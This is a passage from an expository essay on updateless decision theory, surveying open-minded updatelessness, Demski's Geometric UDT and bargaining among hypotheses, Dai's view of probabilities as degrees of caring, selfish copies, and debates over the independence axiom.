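The first is better if *p* is below one tenth. Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, so she plans to always go straight. Then she sees the predictor going straight, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy.

A closed-minded updateless agent would keep to the plan unless it couldn't, for instance because it had just discovered that the rules forbid the planned move. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that is best by that revised prior. If Alice decides that *p* should have been ½, going straight was worth −5, so she swerves.

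She still doesn't update on the predictor's move. If she decides that *p* should have been 5%, always going straight was worth −0.5, so she goes straight and crashes. She does this even though the predictor must be the crazy one, since a normal predictor would have swerved.

Other agents can exploit this open-mindedness. If Alice would settle on ½, a normal predictor can go straight on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She loses 1, while a closed-minded agent would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues define a second version that keeps the old plan whenever revising it would let others exploit the agent. They show that an agent can't always be both safe from exploitation and optimal by its revised prior. They prefer optimality, and in this example the safe agent would lose an average of 5 instead of 1.

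They leave open how to choose the revised prior. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged. Critics object that a newly noticed possibility may give the agent reason to change those ratios.

With the repair, the agent still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because it always knew that the coin could land either way. It may stop paying if it thinks of a new kind of predictor. Suppose it had never considered the contrarian and now gives the two worlds equal probability, and Nesov's predictor requires payment everywhere. Always paying is then worth ½ × 4,950 − ½ × 50 = $2,450 and always refusing is worth $2,500, so the agent refuses. But an agent that gave the contrarian a 10% probability from the start has overlooked nothing, so the repair can help it only by also letting it revise its prior when it finds better principles for choosing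 one. Macé and colleagues mention this extension but don't develop it.

### Learning which prior is the right one

Demski's 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness relies on revisions of that second kind. In its opening example, a predictor tosses a coin once and visits the agent every week. If the coin landed heads, the predictor asks for $100 at each visit. If it landed tails, the predictor pays $10,000 at each visit, provided the agent would have paid on heads. UDT recommends paying every week because the odds never change. Over 50 years, the agent would lose $260,000 on heads or gain $26 million on tails. Demski expected readers to grow uneasy as the weeks went by, but several didn't, and Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share the worry.

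One way to limit the payments is a condition Demski calls eventual learning. At time *t* the agent follows UDT, but its prior is what it believed at an earlier time *f*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) grows without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is half of *t* and the agent sees heads in week 10. It pays through week 19. From week 20 it refuses, because its prior now comes from week 10 or later and includes the result. It still pays for a while on each new coin. Demski offers the condition to show what UDT lacks, not as a rule that every rational agent must obey.

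The main argument concerns what prior to give an AI. If people knew exactly what they valued and could build a UDT agent with those values, they would want it to use their own prior, but nobody can write that prior down. If they had narrowed it to two candidates, and the AI could find out which was theirs, they would want it to update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position towards themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. They should therefore be willing to learn which prior is correct, even if they are updateless about how a coin landed. On this view, the agent in the contrarian's world could drop its 90% if it realized that it never had good grounds for the figure.

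A reader objected that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, because a predictor could punish an agent for revising its prior as easily as for anything else. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen in simple cases, and to gain from being updateless only some of the time. The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, describes the approach broadly as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

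Slepnev doubted that UDT needed the repair. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other loses you $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. A UDT agent with enough time will do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. Slepnev asked why it couldn't find the right values or prior in the same way.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) argues that this works only if the value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on what happens in universes where that hypothesis is false. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and an AI can find out which within seconds. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The last column below assumes that whichever thing people value counts equally in both possible universes. Demski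 calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors", a term from Diffractor.

| Policy | Ex ante value, own universe only | Ex ante value, nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

If its prior includes nosy hypotheses, UDT makes rainbows even after it learns that people value puppies. Demski doesn't want to rule out such hypotheses, because human values may be nosy. For example, someone might care about what happens inside a mathematical structure, and mathematics contains descriptions of other possible worlds.

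Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The fallback, if they can't agree, is the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Π [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)], multiplied over every hypothesis H_i

Each bracket is the gain in expected utility over the fallback if hypothesis H_i is true. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement.

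In the example, the fallback makes what people value, which gives 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy one. Always making rainbows raises the first by 100 and lowers the second by 90, so its product is −9,000. The fallback has a product of 0, and no policy does better. The agent therefore has no reason to switch to all rainbows. (Making what people don't value also scores 0, because hypotheses this nosy don't distinguish between the universes.)

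In counterfactual mugging, the method can give up the $10,000 on tails. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, which yields nothing under either one. Paying loses $100 on heads and gains $10,000 on tails. The product of these two changes is negative, so the agent refuses, as if it had given heads a prior probability of at least 99%. Demski noticed in 2024 that the heads side gets nothing from such a deal. If a second predictor offers the mirror-image game on the same coin, the agent pays in both games, because each side then gains $9,900.

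Whether the agent pays also depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis that covers both results, paying gains $4,950 on average under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. Demski suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, which makes the division matter less. This doesn't help when each coin result is a separate hypothesis, because paying still loses money under one of them.

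The agent's choice also depends on the fallback, which is the outcome if the two sides fail to agree. In a 2024 sketch, Demski set the fallback at $0 and imagined an agent with $500 and a predictor that would come five times. The agent pays on two of the five visits because that gives the largest product of its money on heads and its money on tails. Paying twice leaves $300 on heads and $20,500 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million, compared with 250,000 for never paying and 0 for always paying.

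Demski says the chosen policy is, in general, the one that ordinary UDT would recommend for some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. He calls the agent's actual prior "honest" and the one the bargain implies "fair". With the honest prior, the agent may ignore the true hypothesis however strong the evidence becomes, while the fallback guarantees a minimum payoff under that hypothesis.

One reader thought that always making rainbows was correct if both hypotheses were that nosy, since rainbows are worth more on average. Demski agreed, provided the even odds describe what people value. But the odds might only express uncertainty about people's true values. Always making rainbows would then be a catastrophe if people turned out to value puppies, so Demski would choose the policy that does better by the true values, whichever they are, over the one with the higher average.

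Another reader noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so a policy that does terribly under both hypotheses could get the highest score. The agent can avoid this by considering only policies that cause no loss under any hypothesis. The same reader worried that raising gains to a power would favour improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1. This worry seems mistaken, because measuring utility in smaller units makes the gains larger but multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

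Demski raises a more serious difficulty in *Geometric UDT*. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, any gain under one is a loss under the other. A policy that improves on the fallback under every other hypothesis but leaves these two unchanged still has a product of gains equal to zero, so the agent is indifferent between that policy and the fallback. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. Demski suggests bargaining only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values.

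## Are the preferences behind such policies coherent?

An updateless agent that knows a coin landed heads still gives tails a weight of one half when deciding whether to hand over $100. Beliefs normally change with the evidence, so this weight may not be a belief.

### Weights as degrees of caring

Dai's post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) treats probabilities as weights on possible world histories and compares four interpretations of those weights.

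| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight means | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How strongly the agent believes it is the real one | Which world gets to be real seems arbitrary |
| All of them | How strongly the agent believes it is in that world | Before any observation no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights can't all be equal |
| Some more than others | How real that world is | The degrees of reality seem arbitrary |
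| All of them | How much the agent cares about that world | The weights are arbitrary, but perhaps values are allowed to be |

Any definite set of weights contains some information, even though a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance. For example, an agent could weight each world by how likely a universal computer is to produce it from random input, but the weights would depend on which computer the agent chose, and nothing it knows could justify that choice. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because arbitrary weights are least of a problem under it. It also fits UDT, where the prior is already part of the utility function.

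An agent's choices can't show which reading is right. Suppose two agents face counterfactual mugging. The first gives heads and tails equal weight and values a dollar equally in both. The second gives heads a weight of 0.9 and tails 0.1, but values a dollar on tails nine times as much as a dollar on heads.

| Agent | Weight × value of $1 on heads | Weight × value of $1 on tails | Value of paying |
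|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 4,950 |
| Second | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 8,910 |

All the second agent's products are 1.8 times the first's, so the two agents rank every policy in the same order. Asking them for a probability doesn't distinguish them either. If we reward them in dollars for accurate forecasts before the toss, using the scoring rule from the urn example, both do best by putting heads at 50%. In general, we can multiply a world's weight by any positive number and divide the utilities there by the same number without changing any choice.

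Agents that update have the same ambiguity. Theorists usually remove it by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every world, but no choice the agent makes could prove this assumption wrong.

### Does this make every prior as good as any other?

One reader of Dai's post objected that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. They asked why people shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything turns out well.

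Dai agreed that rationality doesn't determine the weights, and left choosing them to moral philosophy, along with choosing a utility function. But people don't adopt the wishful prior, just as they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good, because they already care about worlds where things can go badly. Dai asked the reader to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the reader still wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, they must already care more about simple worlds.

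The reader thought this was a good point but suspected that the real reason was experience, since wishing for things hadn't worked in the past. But experience isn't enough, because the agent's memories also fit a world that has followed simple laws until today and will break them tomorrow. Only a prior gives the agent a reason to discount that world.

In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy expects there to be a right class of priors but no single right prior. Two priors belong to the same class if the probability each assigns to any event is at most a fixed multiple of the probability the other assigns to it.

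This works better for agents that update, because a limited amount of evidence can outweigh a fixed ratio between their priors. For an updateless agent, the difference may be permanent. In the example with the contrarian predictor, priors of 90% and 50% for Nesov's world differ by at most a factor of five. But if Nesov's predictor requires payment everywhere, the agent with the 90% prior always pays and the agent with the 50% prior always refuses.

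By 2023 Dai was less comfortable with treating such questions as matters of preference. Dai argued that doing so doesn't solve them unless we can also say which preferences are right or show that none are. It also makes it hard to call a prior mistaken. An agent that keeps paying the contrarian might just care very little about the contrarian's world, and then it would have no reason to look for a better prior.

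### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

Suppose somebody is about to copy a selfish agent, pick one of the two copies at random, and offer it a choice. It can keep $1, or give it up so that the other copy receives $100. Before the copying, the agent expects to be either copy with equal probability, so a policy of giving is worth

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 100 = $49.50

The agent would therefore bind both copies to give. Afterwards, the copy that gets the offer knows that the $100 will go to someone else, so if it is selfish and unbound, it keeps the dollar. The payoffs are those of counterfactual mugging divided by 100, and the other copy takes the place of the tails branch.

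Preferences that depend on who or where one is are called indexical, and UDT's utility function can't express them. It assigns one number to each combination of complete world histories. Suppose two copies of an agent are in separate rooms, and the left copy can give up $1 so that the right copy gets $100. If both copies were selfish, the left one would rank the history with the gift below the history without it, and the right one would rank it above. But the copies run the same code with the same utility function, so they must rank the histories the same way. Each copy's input tells it which room it is in, but the utility function doesn't use that input.

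A UDT agent can still favour one person picked out by a description, such as "the copy in the left room". But both copies would then favour the left one, so the right copy would give up its own dollar to make the left copy richer.

Dai (2011), in *Where do selfish values come from?*, sets out three ways to design a selfish agent.

1. Its utility depends on what it perceives, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
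2. Its utility depends on the world and never changes, and its builders include a detailed description of the agent in the utility function.
3. Its utility depends on the world but changes as it learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging and would rewrite themselves if they could. The second kind is stable, but Dai doubted that it fits people, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

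One reader replied that a brain needs only a pointer to itself, much as a computer can store the position of a file without storing the file's contents. The reader added that the same position refers to different data on another computer. This is the problem in the copying case, where both copies inherit the same pointer but it refers to a different person for each.

An agent of the third kind would freeze its present values and become an agent of the second kind. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values was a mistake, and go back to their earlier values. Someone who went back to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai didn't know which was right, or whether people should keep a seemingly irrational decision theory because they value having one that isn't too alien.

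Kosoy compares selfishness between copies to hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person values a reward *t* days away at its amount divided by 1 + *t*. On day zero, $15 on day eleven is worth 15/12 = 1.25 and $10 on day ten is worth 10/11 = 0.91, so they plan to wait for the $15. On day ten, the $10 is worth 10 and the $15 only 7.5, so they take the $10. In both cases, versions of one person at different times or in different places disagree about what matters. Kosoy accepts that this may describe human psychology, but thinks rational agents should settle the disagreement by internal negotiation and end up with one consistent set of values. In her view, committing to care about one's copies is always sensible, so failing to do so is irrational.

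The comparison works best if the agent expects to be copied, because it can then commit while it still stands to gain. A selfish copy that has already received the offer gains nothing by negotiating, since the other copy has nothing to give in return. Saying that it should have committed earlier repeats the argument for paying after heads, which people who refuse to pay already reject.

### The independence axiom

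Expected utility theory rests on axioms about preferences between gambles. One of them, the independence axiom, states that for any gambles A, B and C, and any probability *p* above zero, an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers

*p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C

If two mixtures share a part, C, then C shouldn't affect the choice between them. So a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either of them.

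Two months before introducing UDT, Dai described a case that seems to break this rule. An agent and its copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. The first button gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and the second gives vaccine B. The third gives A to the original and B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of the two to get a vaccine that works. Suppose only one vaccine works, and A and B are equally likely to be the one. Since the agent and its copy reason alike, they press the same button. If they press the first or second, they both get the same vaccine, which works half the time. If they press the third, they get different vaccines, so one of them always gets the one that works.

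An agent that assigns probability one half to being the original sees the third button as an even mixture of the other two. The axiom then implies that this button is no better than the others, but it is clearly the best choice.

Dai traced the problem to how the agent describes the consequences. "I get vaccine A" has no fixed value, because its worth depends on what the other one gets. The axiom holds if the agent describes what both get, as in "One of us gets A and the other gets B", because the value of that outcome is fixed. But the outcome is then the same whichever of the two the agent is, so the probability of being the original no longer affects the choice.

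Dai later argued that Savage's axioms don't cover such cases either. Savage treats a state of the world as independent of what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on whether he drove past the first, as Piccione and Rubinstein had noted. Dai thought this explained why people had made so little progress on the absent-minded driver and Sleeping Beauty within the usual framework.

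UDT1 also allows preferences that break the axiom even when the agent has no copies. In another of Dai's examples, an agent can have an apple or an orange for free, or pay a penny for a box that contains one or the other, depending on a coin toss. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to buy the box. A UDT1 agent might buy it because the agent wants an apple in one world and an orange in the other, and doesn't mind which world has which fruit.

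Suppose this agent gives a utility of 1 to either combination of different fruits and 0 to either combination of the same fruit. No weights can reproduce these numbers. If U were a sum with one term for each world, then ⟨apple, orange⟩ and ⟨orange, apple⟩ together would contain the same four terms as ⟨apple, apple⟩ and ⟨orange, orange⟩, so the two totals would be equal, but they are 2 and 0. These utilities therefore contain no products to divide into beliefs and values, whereas the products in the earlier example could be divided in many ways. Dai concluded that such an agent has no belief about which world is real.

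### Does UDT have to give up the axiom?

Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) argues in *On The Independence Axiom* that rational agents need not satisfy the independence axiom. The essay relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the axiom. An agent that gives up consequentialism can therefore violate independence and still carry out its plans, so nobody can exploit it by getting it to change its mind partway through. Kendiukhov also quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who called expected utility maximisation "a mistake" because every argument for it that he knew assumed agents stop caring about worlds they have ruled out.

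However, paying in counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the axiom. The axiom compares mixtures that share the same C, whereas the policy of paying yields $10,000 on tails and the policy of refusing yields $0. An agent can prefer keeping $100 to losing it, prefer the policy of paying, and still satisfy independence. One reader similarly objected that a UDT agent obeys the axiom when it chooses between policies. Kendiukhov accepted that this was possible and said the essay was meant to criticize the usual practice of applying the axiom to each choice separately.

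Some people defend the independence axiom by describing outcomes in more detail. If someone seems to violate it because they would regret missing a sure prize, we can count the regret as part of the outcome. Kendiukhov objects that if redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour fit the axiom, the axiom no longer forbids anything. The vaccine case shows that a fuller description is sometimes what the agent needs. But it wouldn't help with the fruit unless the description of what happens in one world also included what happens in the other.

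It is also unclear why an updateless agent would need the independence axiom. The axiom concerns how an agent's preferences between different gambles fit together, but an agent that chooses one policy with one fixed prior makes only one choice. A participant in an earlier discussion pointed out that such an agent has no other decision to be consistent with.

Dai commented on Kendiukhov's essay in March 2026 that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. Nesov had observed in 2009 that the difficulty extends beyond uncertainty about who or where one is, and Dai had this in mind when writing up UDT. That version of UDT still maximised expected utility when the agent was uncertain about mathematics, and as far as Dai knew, nobody had yet worked out whether it should.

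### Must an agent's decisions share a purpose?

In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski looks for coherence among an agent's decisions instead of in its preferences over gambles. Demski rejects the compromise that UDT is right about policies and updateful theories are right about acts, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another.

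Demski models a decision problem as a process that consults the agent's decision procedure, perhaps several times and with different information, and then produces an outcome. The problem is calibrated for an agent if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when that agent faces the problem. The problem in which a brain lesion makes people smoke isn't calibrated for CDT agents. They would all smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with having the lesion among them.

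Whether calibration favours UDT depends on how we define it. *Observation calibration* lets a predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the box will be empty. UDT gets the best average results by this standard. *Subjective-state calibration* also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate when the predictor is only imagining it, so the agent must know that it might be imaginary. An updateful agent can then choose well for the same reason as one that suspects it is a simulation. Demski sees merit in both definitions. The first is more general, but the problem doesn't supply the prior that UDT needs, whereas CDT and EDT don't need one.

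Demski thinks an agent's decisions shouldn't conflict under either definition. By one possible test, they conflict if a different decision procedure would be better according to the agent's preferences at some of its decisions and no worse according to its preferences at the others.

Demski also suggests that an agent may be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and that its decisions share a purpose if they share this uncertainty. An agent with no such uncertainty should be fully updateless, while one that treats every fact as bearing on what it should care about should be fully updateful. An agent could then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging because it wants to do well in the real world and learns which world that is from how the coin landed. Dai's third kind of selfish agent, which cares about fewer people as it learns more, is similar. Dai counted it as inconsistent because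 it would rewrite itself. Demski allows for such an agent, though he says he hasn't fully worked out the idea.

In the copying case, whether selfish copies fail the test about conflict depends on whether one or both of them get the offer. If only one copy gets the offer, giving leaves it $1 worse off, so it can keep its dollar without failing the test. If both copies get the offer and both refuse, each keeps only $1 when each could have had $100, so they fail.
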